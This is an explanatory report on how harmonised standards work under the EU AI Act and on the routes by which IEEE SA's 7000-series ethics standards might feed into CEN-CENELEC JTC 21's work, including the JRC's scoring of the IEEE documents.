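# The IEEE Standards Association and the harmonised standards of the EU AI Act

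## What harmonised standards do under the AI Act and who writes them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants and the AI in some medical devices. The legislators wrote these requirements in broad terms and left the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests to support a particular law. Only the three European standardisation organisations may write them: CEN (most fields), CENELEC (electrical technology) and ETSI (telecommunications).

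The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) is the standards-writing arm of IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers based in the United States. It began publishing standards on the ethics of AI systems before the AI Act existed, but it is not one of the bodies that write harmonised standards for the Act. How useful its standards are to a company selling AI in Europe depends on what a harmonised standard does in law and how one is written.

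### Essential requirements and technical detail

Since the "New Approach" of 1985, EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the rest to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A law on toys or lifts can then stay short while engineers revise the standards under it. Regulation (EU) 1025/2012 now governs how the Commission and the standards bodies work together.

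The AI Act extends this method to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. These new risks are harder to write standards for, because there is no test for discrimination comparable to the one for a lift cable.

Under Article 8 of the Act, a high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 17 adds a duty for the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. CEN and CENELEC gave the job of writing the standards to a joint technical committee, JTC 21. The table pairs each requirement with the JTC 21 documents whose titles match it, as listed in July 2026 in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

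| Article | What the Act requires | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Suitable, well-governed data, with checks for bias | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) |
| 11 | Technical documentation | No separate topic in the Commission's request |
| 12 | Automatic logging of events | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13 | Transparency and instructions for those who use the system | prEN 18229-2 |
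| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18281 (accuracy in computer vision), prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) |
| 17 | A quality management system for the provider | EN 18286:2026 |

Another draft, prEN 18285, covers conformity assessment, the check under Article 43 that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market.

### What a provider gains by following one

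A high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity if the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Authorities must then presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. In its public answers on AI standards, the Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must disprove conformity. Without such a standard, a provider has to argue from the text of the Act alone that its data were good enough or its human oversight was adequate, and it cannot know in advance whether an inspector will agree.

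The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to those requirements. A provider that follows a standard on quality management therefore gains no presumption for the requirements on data or human oversight. Even where the presumption applies, an authority with evidence that a system falls short can still act.

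Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and a provider may instead use an IEEE standard or its own methods if it can show that the result meets the Act. For biometric systems, however, Article 43 lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are missing. Otherwise the provider must use an outside assessor, called a "notified body". Providers of the other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess themselves either way, so for them the benefit of following harmonised standards is mostly legal certainty.

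### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, which the standards bodies can refuse. The Commission adopted the request for AI, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final text of the Act. The standards bodies call the new version, M/613, an amendment, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally repeals and replaces the earlier decision.

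The list of ten topics stayed the same: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission wants technical specifications with "objectively verifiable criteria" where possible, and it wants each standard to state clearly which legal requirements it covers.

Drafting then passes to JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, runs its secretariat. Experts must apply through their own country's standards body, and more than 20 countries take part. Working groups do the detailed work by consensus. Seven Commission officials observe the committee. They explain the law and warn of drafts that look likely to fail the later review, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

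Four European associations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions also follow the work, with EU funding. The small firms' association, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group on risk and quality management.

The individual experts' employers are harder to identify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the process, and asked for experts' affiliations to be published. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure is inconclusive because the independents may include consultants, whose clients the complainant wanted disclosed, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The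 Commission also defended a central role for industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration but suggests how the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open.

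Outsiders can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry. The national standards bodies circulate the finished draft, collect comments from anyone interested and send them to JTC 21, which reviews them. The national members then normally hold a formal vote before the standard is ratified.

The Commission's assessment determines whether the standard will have legal effect. The Commission hires outside consultants to assess standards for some laws, but for the AI Act it relies on its own AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service. The reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. In a trial run in February 2025,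 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft then in progress. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The standard gives no presumption of conformity until then. This citation also changes the standard's legal status. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The Commission reads both rulings as applying only after citation, so JTC 21's working papers remain closed. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

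### IEEE SA and the 7000 series

Engineers, academics, lawyers and others from any country draft IEEE SA's standards in working groups, which they join as individuals rather than as national delegates. Some projects admit companies instead. Each draft then goes to a ballot among people who have signed up to vote on that standard. IEEE SA checks that no single interest, such as producers or users, dominates the ballot group. A draft passes if at least 75% of the group return a ballot and at least 75% of those voting for or against approve. In CEN and CENELEC, countries vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. The IEEE 7000 series, on ethical concerns in system design, is named after IEEE 7000-2021, which sets out a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into design requirements. IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels of transparency for autonomous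 systems, and IEEE 7003-2024 covers algorithmic bias. Other published documents cover data privacy (7002), employers' handling of staff data (7005), formal vocabularies for ethical robotics (7007), fail-safe design (7009), effects on human well-being (7010) and machines that imitate empathy (7014). None of them gives a presumption of conformity, because EU law does not recognise IEEE SA as a European standardisation organisation.

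### Missed deadlines and the first citation

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. That would have left providers more than a year to adapt before August 2026, the original date for most of the high-risk rules. By September 2024 the two organisations were already reporting significant delays, and they missed the deadline. The Commission's new decision of 23 June 2025 moved it to 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks away, and they missed that too. (Slides that JTC 21 presented to a Council working party that September give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the decision itself.)

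In the same slides, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21's explanation was that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to standards drafting. The Commission's trial review suggests another reason. In early 2025, two months before the first deadline, the drafts still had problems of structure and scope, which last-minute editing would not fix.

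In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. First, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. Second, a draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without a formal vote, with the enquiry comments held over for the next version. This saves time, but a national body that spots a technical flaw during the enquiry may have to wait for the next version to see it corrected.

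The legislators also changed the Act's dates. The European Parliament voted for the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and was published on 24 July. Its recitals list the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the change. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The Commission is also to ask the standards bodies for further documents linking the AI Act's standards to those for the product laws.

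The first result, EN 18286:2026, came that same summer. It sets out how a provider should establish and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires. JTC 21 wrote it because the Commission had judged the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for this purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a different concept of risk, and its management system has a different overall aim.

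The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the boards had adopted their measures. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the committee worked through all the comments and that the text went to a formal vote rather than taking the short cut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, making it the first harmonised standard under the AI Act.

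European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the other requested standards as still under development. The risk management draft, prEN 18228, which matters to every provider of a high-risk system, was in public enquiry until the end of July 2026. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did to get from the close of enquiry to citation, it would be cited in the spring or summer of 2027, leaving providers perhaps half a year before the December date. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027.

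## Why IEEE cannot write a harmonised standard, and the routes open to it

IEEE cannot write harmonised standards because it is not on either of two short lists of organisations in EU law. The quality of an organisation's standards is not a criterion for either list.

### Two closed lists

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification adopted by a "recognised standardisation body", which may be international, European or national. Four further definitions matter for IEEE:

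- A European standard is "a standard adopted by a European standardisation organisation".
- A harmonised standard is "a European standard adopted on the basis of a request" that the Commission has made "for the application of Union harmonisation legislation".
- A European standardisation organisation is "an organisation listed in Annex I". The annex has three entries: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
- An international standardisation body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The definition contains no test by which a fourth body could qualify.

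IEEE appears on neither list. It is also not a national body, which a member state would have to notify to the Commission. Under the regulation, IEEE 7001 is therefore a "technical specification" (a document that sets technical requirements), not a standard.

IEEE is not a European standardisation organisation, so the Commission cannot send it a standardisation request, and IEEE cannot adopt a text that the Commission could cite. It could not vote on such a text inside CEN or CENELEC either, because under a 2022 amendment only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request, start new work under it or adopt the resulting standard. Adding IEEE to the list of European standardisation organisations in Annex I would take new legislation, because the Commission can update the list itself only when a listed organisation changes its name or structure.

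IEEE's absence from the international list costs it a shortcut. CEN has a standing arrangement with ISO, the Vienna agreement, and CENELEC has one with IEC, the Frankfurt agreement, under which international standards can become European ones. IEEE has to bring ISO or IEC on board first, or persuade a European committee case by case. (World trade rules define an international standard more loosely, without a list of bodies.)

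### A credit-scoring provider that follows IEEE 7001

Suppose a company sells banks a system that scores loan applicants and fully complies with IEEE 7001, the transparency standard. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so from 2 December 2027 the system must meet Article 13 on transparency and the other requirements for high-risk systems.

The company can use its IEEE work as evidence. Annex IV of the AI Act requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe its solutions in detail and to list the other standards and specifications it has used. IEEE 7001 belongs on that list. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a review of IEEE documents for the JRC, found that the user documentation and training material in a draft of 7001 fitted Article 13 well.

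The company gets no presumption of conformity. If an authority doubts that bank staff can interpret the scores, the company must show, point by point, how its work under IEEE 7001 satisfies Article 13. Proving that it followed IEEE 7001 perfectly is not enough, because no EU body has decided that following the standard satisfies Article 13.

If a competitor followed a cited transparency standard, its system would be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 13 that the standard covers, and the authority would have to show that it did not. Neither company would need a notified body.

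No provider can yet rely on a harmonised standard for transparency. The only cited standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and JTC 21's transparency standard is still a draft. Every provider, including one that uses IEEE 7001, therefore has to argue from the text of the Act that it meets the transparency requirements.

### Joint publication with ISO and IEC

IEEE's best-established route is through the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO (2008) announced an agreement with IEEE to develop standards jointly and adopt each other's, at first in information technology, intelligent transport and health informatics. IEEE's arrangement with IEC is older. It began with a procedure for submitting finished IEEE standards to IEC, and the two later added joint drafting from the start, according to Electricity Forum's *IEEE, IEC expand standards agreement*.

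IEEE 7000, the process for building ethical values into a design, has gone halfway along this route. The full journey to a presumption of conformity would have five steps:

1. IEEE publishes the standard, as it did in 2021.
2. ISO and IEC adopt it. The result, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, came out on 16 November 2022, the date in BSI's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), the British catalogue entry.
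3. A European committee, such as JTC 21, agrees to take it on.
4. The national bodies put the text through public enquiry and a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish it with the prefix "EN".
5. The Commission finds that it meets the standardisation request and the Act, and cites it in the Official Journal.

The third step has precedents. JTC 21 has adopted several international AI standards as European ones, including EN ISO/IEC 22989 on terms and concepts. These came from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. But 24748-7000 came from SC 7, which works on software and systems engineering, according to DIN's entry in the German catalogue, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000* (2022). An agreement to reuse SC 42's work would not automatically cover it.

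ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 does not appear to have become a European standard. CEN's members must publish every European standard as a national one, so an adopted version would appear in their catalogues as "BS EN" or "DIN EN". The British and German entries show only the international designation. The Estonian entry, EVS's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, since a European version could have a separate entry.

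The fifth step would be the hardest. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought that ISO and IEC's adoption of IEEE 7000 would make European adoption easier, but they also wanted changes to the standard. IEEE 7000 lets its user choose the values, whereas the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard also deals mainly with the early stages of design.

Making such changes to an international text is awkward, as the procedure under the Frankfurt agreement shows. Techniques de l'Ingénieur traces that agreement to predecessors signed in Lugano in 1991 and Dresden in 1996. IEC drafts the standard while CENELEC follows the work, and the two vote on it in parallel. According to CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, reviewers may check a draft against EU law up to four times, with 35 days for each check. Once the final vote opens, nobody can alter the main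 text. If the text still does not satisfy EU law, CENELEC can write "common modifications", which leave Europe and the rest of the world with different versions, or wait for IEC to revise the standard.

24748-7000 is already published, so its text is fixed. A European version that met the Act would probably need modifications of this kind, which would remove one attraction of a joint standard: a single text for all markets.

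Joint standards have become European standards in other fields, such as EN IEC/IEEE 62209-1528, which covers how to measure the radio energy the body absorbs from a mobile phone. The available sources do not establish whether the Commission has cited a European version of a joint IEC/IEEE or ISO/IEEE standard as harmonised. CENELEC's guidance explains how IEC texts in general can be cited, but gives no example that carries IEEE's name.

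### Direct adoption by JTC 21

JTC 21 could also take a text directly from IEEE. Under its scope, as iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces it, the committee must consider "standards from other relevant organisations" as well as international ones. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) went further and promised that the committee would, in its first work programme, look at documents from industry forums and consortia for possible adoption.

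A national body would normally start by proposing a new work item. The committee then decides on the proposal by simple majority, with one vote per country, under CEN's published rules for joint committees. Enquiry, formal vote and the Commission's assessment follow, as for any other harmonised standard. IEEE would also have to license its text, because it owns the copyright.

No source shows JTC 21 adopting a complete IEEE standard in this way. The committee's scope only requires it to consider outside work. The Commission's request expires in February 2027, so an adoption started today would probably need an extension or a new request.

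A general cooperation agreement could settle matters such as copyright in advance, but IEEE does not seem to have one with CEN and CENELEC. IEEE SA's *Consensus and Collaboration* lists some thirty partners, including ISO, IEC, ITU, ETSI and the Hungarian standards body, but not CEN or CENELEC. The agreements listed on the CEN-CENELEC website do not include one with IEEE.

The second list is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers national and regional standards bodies and omits ASTM International, an American standards developer with which CEN began a formal collaboration (ASTM International, 2019). CEN is therefore willing to make arrangements with organisations like IEEE. IEEE SA's own list is better evidence, since IEEE SA would have good reason to mention such an agreement.

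IEEE does have a memorandum of understanding with ETSI, recorded in ETSI's *Partnership Agreements View* (2024). The ETSI groups it names include those for broadband radio and cybersecurity. The memorandum is little help with the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC.

### Liaisons

A liaison lets an outside organisation follow a committee's work and contribute to it without a vote. ISO has three categories. Category A is for organisations that make "an effective contribution" to a committee's work, category B for those that only want to be kept informed, and category C for those active in a single working group.

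IEEE has a category-A liaison with SC 42, which lets it send comments and drafts to the committee. Soler Garrido and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two sides had re-established the liaison, and they hoped it would lead to cooperation with CEN and CENELEC. SC 42's members decide what to use from IEEE, and JTC 21 then decides whether to adopt the result. The Commission can still find the international text unsuitable, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

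A liaison with JTC 21 itself would be more direct. The OPC Foundation, which develops standards for exchanging industrial data, set a precedent when it announced a liaison agreement with CEN and CENELEC in 2026. According to *Supporting Europe's Digital Product Passport vision* (2026), it takes part directly in the working groups of JTC 24, the committee for digital product passports. JTC 21 promised in its business plan to seek liaisons, but it is unclear from the available sources whether IEEE has one with the committee.

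### Workshop agreements

IEEE has already worked with CEN and CENELEC on a workshop agreement, a document that any group of interested parties can write outside the technical committees. The proposer approaches a national standards body or the CEN-CENELEC management centre. A national body provides the secretariat, and the organisers publish a call for participants. Those who join then draft and approve the text.

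In 2021 IEEE SA, the German electrotechnical committee DKE and the French national body proposed such a workshop on "digital sovereignty" (CEN-CENELEC, 2021). The call for participants went out that May. Fifteen organisations, including IEEE SA, Orange and Panasonic's European research centre, approved the text in March 2023, and CEN-CENELEC published it in June as *Digital Sovereignty* (2023).

The agreement defines digital sovereignty, roughly, as the ability to decide and act in line with one's own values while managing digital dependencies. It also recommends ethical standards backed by a conformity mark, and a footnote cites IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, as a development already under way. IEEE thus got its work mentioned in a CEN-CENELEC publication, but according to its cover page, the document "can in no way be held as being an official standard".

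A workshop agreement cannot be a harmonised standard, because the workshop's participants adopt it, not CEN or CENELEC. It could still serve as a first draft of one, since CEN-CENELEC's guide to the procedure, *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024), provides for converting an agreement into another type of document. JTC 21's business plan lists speed as the advantage, estimating 12 to 18 months for a workshop agreement and three to five years for a European standard, though the digital sovereignty workshop took about two years.

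Under CEN's instructions, a workshop also "cannot deal with safety aspects". The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems exist partly to protect health and safety, so a workshop on risk management would be hard to justify, though one on transparency documents might be possible.

### Experts on national committees

People can bring IEEE's ideas into JTC 21 without any agreement between the organisations. An engineer who helped write IEEE 7001 can join JTC 21 through their national standards body and propose the same approach there.

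This route is probably the easiest to open and the hardest to trace. Experts may reuse IEEE's ideas, but they need its permission to copy its text, so a borrowed idea may appear in the European standard reworded and uncredited. JTC 21's platform does not show its experts' affiliations, so outsiders cannot count how many have also worked on IEEE standards.

### References inside a European standard

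JTC 21 could refer to an IEEE document in a European standard without adopting the document itself. A "normative" reference makes all or part of the document a requirement of the standard. For example, if a European transparency standard cited in the Official Journal required providers to apply a clause of IEEE 7001, they would have to follow that clause to claim the presumption of conformity. Listing IEEE 7001 in the bibliography would not create this requirement.

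Under CENELEC's guidance, a standard may cite EN, ISO and IEC standards as normative references. It may cite other documents only exceptionally, where no EN, ISO or IEC standard exists and the reviewers can consult the document. The guidance covers standards drafted with IEC, but JTC 21's own drafts face a similar review.

Under this rule, JTC 21 could refer to 24748-7000 in the ordinary way, because joint publication made it an ISO and IEC standard. To refer to IEEE 7001 or IEEE 7003, the standard on algorithmic bias, the committee would have to show that the recognised bodies had nothing suitable, which becomes harder as SC 42 and JTC 21 publish more of their own work. No source shows a harmonised standard for the AI Act with a normative reference to an IEEE document.

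### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write technical requirements itself. It can do so only if it has requested harmonised standards and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered inadequate standards. It must also have cited no suitable standard and expect to cite none within a reasonable period. The Commission consults the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft.

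The Act defines common specifications as a set of "technical specifications" as defined in Regulation 1025/2012. That term covers documents from any author, so the Commission could base its text on IEEE 7001 if IEEE agreed to the use of its material. A system that followed the Commission's text would receive a presumption of conformity. This is the only way IEEE's content could gain that effect without a vote in CEN or CENELEC.

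Common specifications also bind more tightly than harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The Commission has used such powers under the EU's medical device laws, but it has treated them as a fallback for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, which meets one condition for using them. But as long as their drafts are progressing, the Commission can expect to have standards to cite and has little reason to replace them. No source shows it preparing common specifications from an IEEE text.

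### Public procurement

The last route gives IEEE official recognition but no presumption of conformity. Article 13 of the EU's standardisation regulation lets the Commission "identify" specifications in information and communication technology that public buyers may refer to in tenders, mainly so that systems work together. A member state can propose a document, or the Commission can act on its own initiative. Either way, the Commission must consult a platform of standards bodies, member states and other interested parties. Under Article 14, identified documents count as common technical specifications in EU procurement law.

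Under Annex II, IEEE is an eligible author because it is a non-profit professional society and not a recognised standards body. Annex II also requires the process to be open, transparent and based on consensus. The document must have market acceptance and be available to users on reasonable terms.

The obstacle is the annex's coherence condition, which requires the specification to cover an area where the EU does not expect new European standards within a reasonable period, or where existing ones are obsolete or not widely used. JTC 21 is drafting standards on transparency and bias now, so IEEE 7001 and 7003 would probably not meet this condition. Standard 24748-7000 does not qualify because Article 13 excludes international standards.

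No source establishes whether the Commission has ever identified an IEEE document under Article 13. If it identified IEEE 7001, a city buying a system to assess benefit claims could ask bidders to follow that standard. The winning bidder would still have to prove separately that its system complied with the AI Act.

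## How well the IEEE 7000 series fits the Act, and what was taken up

IEEE's documents are worth bringing into European standards only if they would help a provider meet the AI Act. In the JRC's January 2023 report, Soler Garrido and colleagues compared eight of these documents with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. They wrote mainly for the European standards bodies, which were about to plan their work on the Act.

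### How the JRC scored the documents

Two JRC experts reviewed each document separately, using a common questionnaire, and then met to agree on a result. They gave the document a "coverage" score of up to 1 for each relevant article of the Act, roughly its breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth. A score of 1 means the document covers the whole article in ideal detail. A document that covered three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would score about 0.56, so a middling score can reflect fairly good coverage.

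| IEEE document | Risk management (Art. 9) | Data (10) | Record-keeping (12) | Transparency (13) | Human oversight (14) | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (15) | Quality management (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| 7001 (draft), transparency | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| 7003 (draft), bias | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
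| 7010, well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| 2841 (draft), deep learning | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Certification criteria, accountability | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Certification criteria, transparency | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Certification criteria, bias | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

A dash means that the reviewers gave no score because the document had little to offer on that article.

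The scores come from discussion rather than measurement, and Soler Garrido and colleagues warn readers not to rely on them alone. For example, a good standard on bias gets modest scores in several columns, because bias affects most of the Act's requirements but has no article of its own.

The scores are also dated. IEEE supplied several of the documents as unpublished drafts, and the experts compared them with the Commission's April 2021 proposal, not with the Act that became law in 2024.

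### IEEE 7000: from values to design requirements

A development team that follows IEEE 7000 works out how and where people will use the system, and consults those it may affect about possible harms and benefits. It then ranks the values at stake, such as fairness or privacy, writes "ethical requirements" for them and turns these into technical controls. The team keeps records that let an outsider trace a control back to the value behind it.

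For example, a company building a credit-scoring system might learn from loan applicants that unexplained refusals bother them most. It could then rank transparency highly, require a reason for every refusal, and build a function that shows the main factors in each score.

The standard scored 0.56 for risk management because it covers consultation, the system's intended purpose and the systematic treatment of risks. It didn't score higher because it mostly stops at the early stages of design, while Article 9 requires a process that continues for as long as the system is in use and includes what the provider learns after the sale. The standard also has useful advice about data quality and bias, but only in non-binding sections. It scored 0.33 for transparency because it includes a process for telling users about risks.

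A more basic objection is that IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values to its user. A lender could follow every step, rank privacy and transparency highest, and treat discrimination as a minor concern. The standard does tell users to give priority to legal requirements, which narrows the problem. Even so, a certificate of compliance would not show that the lender had dealt with the risks in the Act, so someone would have to examine the chosen values separately. The JRC team wanted any European version to put health, safety and fundamental rights first, as the Act does, and to make them part of the conformity check.

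The JRC also compared IEEE 7000 with ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 covers the whole life cycle and lists sources of AI risk, but it consists mostly of advice, so an auditor would find few firm requirements to check. It also deals with risks to an organisation, whereas Article 9 concerns the risks that a product poses to people. IEEE 7000 starts from the product and the people it affects, and its requirements are easier to audit. Neither document has detailed checklists for assessing and reducing particular AI risks.

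### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, including ordinary users, expert users and accident investigators. A provider chooses levels to suit the system's purpose, and an assessor tests whether the system reaches them. The first two levels for users require documentation, worked scenarios and interactive training material. At higher levels, the system must explain its decisions, in some cases in ordinary language.

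The draft scored 0.75 for record-keeping, the highest score in the review. It called for providers to record inputs, outputs and decisions with timestamps, in standard formats, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident. The reviewers found no other standard with this kind of detail on AI logging.

The draft scored much lower on transparency, at 0.22, even though transparency is its subject. It covered only some of the items that Article 13 requires providers to include in the instructions for use, because it concentrated on explaining how a system behaves. On human oversight (0.38), it helped people understand and monitor a system but had little on how they could intervene. Assessors could also disagree about the meaning of some of its terms, such as "detailed" and "appropriate".

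Soler Garrido and colleagues doubted that providers could reach the highest levels. Some explanation methods gave reasons that might not reflect how the system had reached its decision, and some gave different reasons for the same case on different runs. A convincing but wrong explanation could also lead a human supervisor to trust the system too much. The reviewers accepted that trustworthy explanations would be among the best aids to oversight, and objected only that the methods were immature. They also noted that the Act does not strictly require such explanations. They were judging the methods of early 2023, so their conclusions would need checking against current ones.

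The draft they reviewed dates from October 2021, and the published standard carries the same year, so there was little time for major changes.

### IEEE 7003: finding and treating bias

IEEE 7003 sets out how to look for bias throughout a system's life. A team identifies who could suffer from bias and where people will use the system, then examines the data, the algorithm and the outputs. The team also looks for proxies, which are data that can stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. It chooses and justifies measures of bias, sets limits on where the system may be used, and watches for changes in performance after release.

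The draft scored 0.60 on data and 0.56 on risk management. The JRC reviewed the January 2022 version, which was still incomplete. The reviewers wanted more detail on how to choose fairness measures and thresholds, how to tell justified from unjustified bias, and when to stop a project.

The final standard came out on 24 January 2025, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025). Because this was three years after the draft, the scores are a weaker guide to the final text than they are for IEEE 7001. IEEE's official description (2024) names three elements that the draft already had: criteria for choosing validation data, guidance on the limits of a system's use, and advice on managing users' expectations. The description is too brief to show whether the working group resolved the questions about measures and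 thresholds.

### What the JRC recommended

The JRC team encouraged European standardisers to adopt IEEE documents or take selected parts of them. Its main suggestions were:

- Treat IEEE 7003 as a priority source on bias, with ISO/IEC work adding measures and techniques.
- Use the logging material in IEEE 7001 and the parts on users' understanding, but give priority to levels of transparency that providers can realistically reach.
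- Consider IEEE 7000 for risk management once someone has extended it to the full life cycle and tied it to the Act's protected interests.
- Select some of the certification criteria as a possible basis for conformity assessment.

The team thought bias and logging could go into a single European standard on trustworthiness, which JTC 21 was then planning. A follow-up, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023), found that the international standards on JTC 21's list covered the Act only in part. JTC 21 already planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with European standards.

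### What reached JTC 21's drafts

JTC 21 at first intended to use IEEE's work. In slides from February 2024, CEN-CENELEC planned to "adopt or adapt" ISO/IEC standards and to adapt work from IEEE and several other organisations "where available and legal". The word "legal" probably refers to copyright. The same slides listed risk management and trustworthiness among the "homegrown" European standards.

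The public evidence on what happened next is incomplete. JTC 21's working papers are closed, but outsiders can read each draft during its public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Standards catalogues also offer free samples of some drafts. The samples for risk management and logging include the normative references and some definitions with their sources, but leave out the bibliography. Readers can tell from these samples whether JTC 21 made an IEEE document binding, but not whether an expert reworded an idea from one.

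JTC 21 finished the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Enquiry dates differ between countries, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry ran until 11 November 2026.

The sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has one normative reference, to JTC 21's own logging standard. The draft mentions IEEE only as co-publisher, with ISO and IEC, of two standards from which it takes definitions. These cover software testing and system life cycles, and neither belongs to the 7000 series.

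The draft's structure also points to another source. It proceeds from hazards to hazardous situations to harm, and it takes the term "risk management file" from EN ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. Its introduction bases the document on established principles of product safety, whereas IEEE 7000 begins with asking people about their values.

The draft nevertheless deals with most of the JRC's complaints about existing standards. It covers the whole life cycle, including monitoring after sale, and has sections on testing and on the risks that remain after controls. It also names health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests to protect. The provider sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, because the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". JTC 21 has therefore only partly answered the objection about value neutrality, since the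 draft specifies what a provider must protect but leaves the provider considerable freedom to decide how far to protect it.

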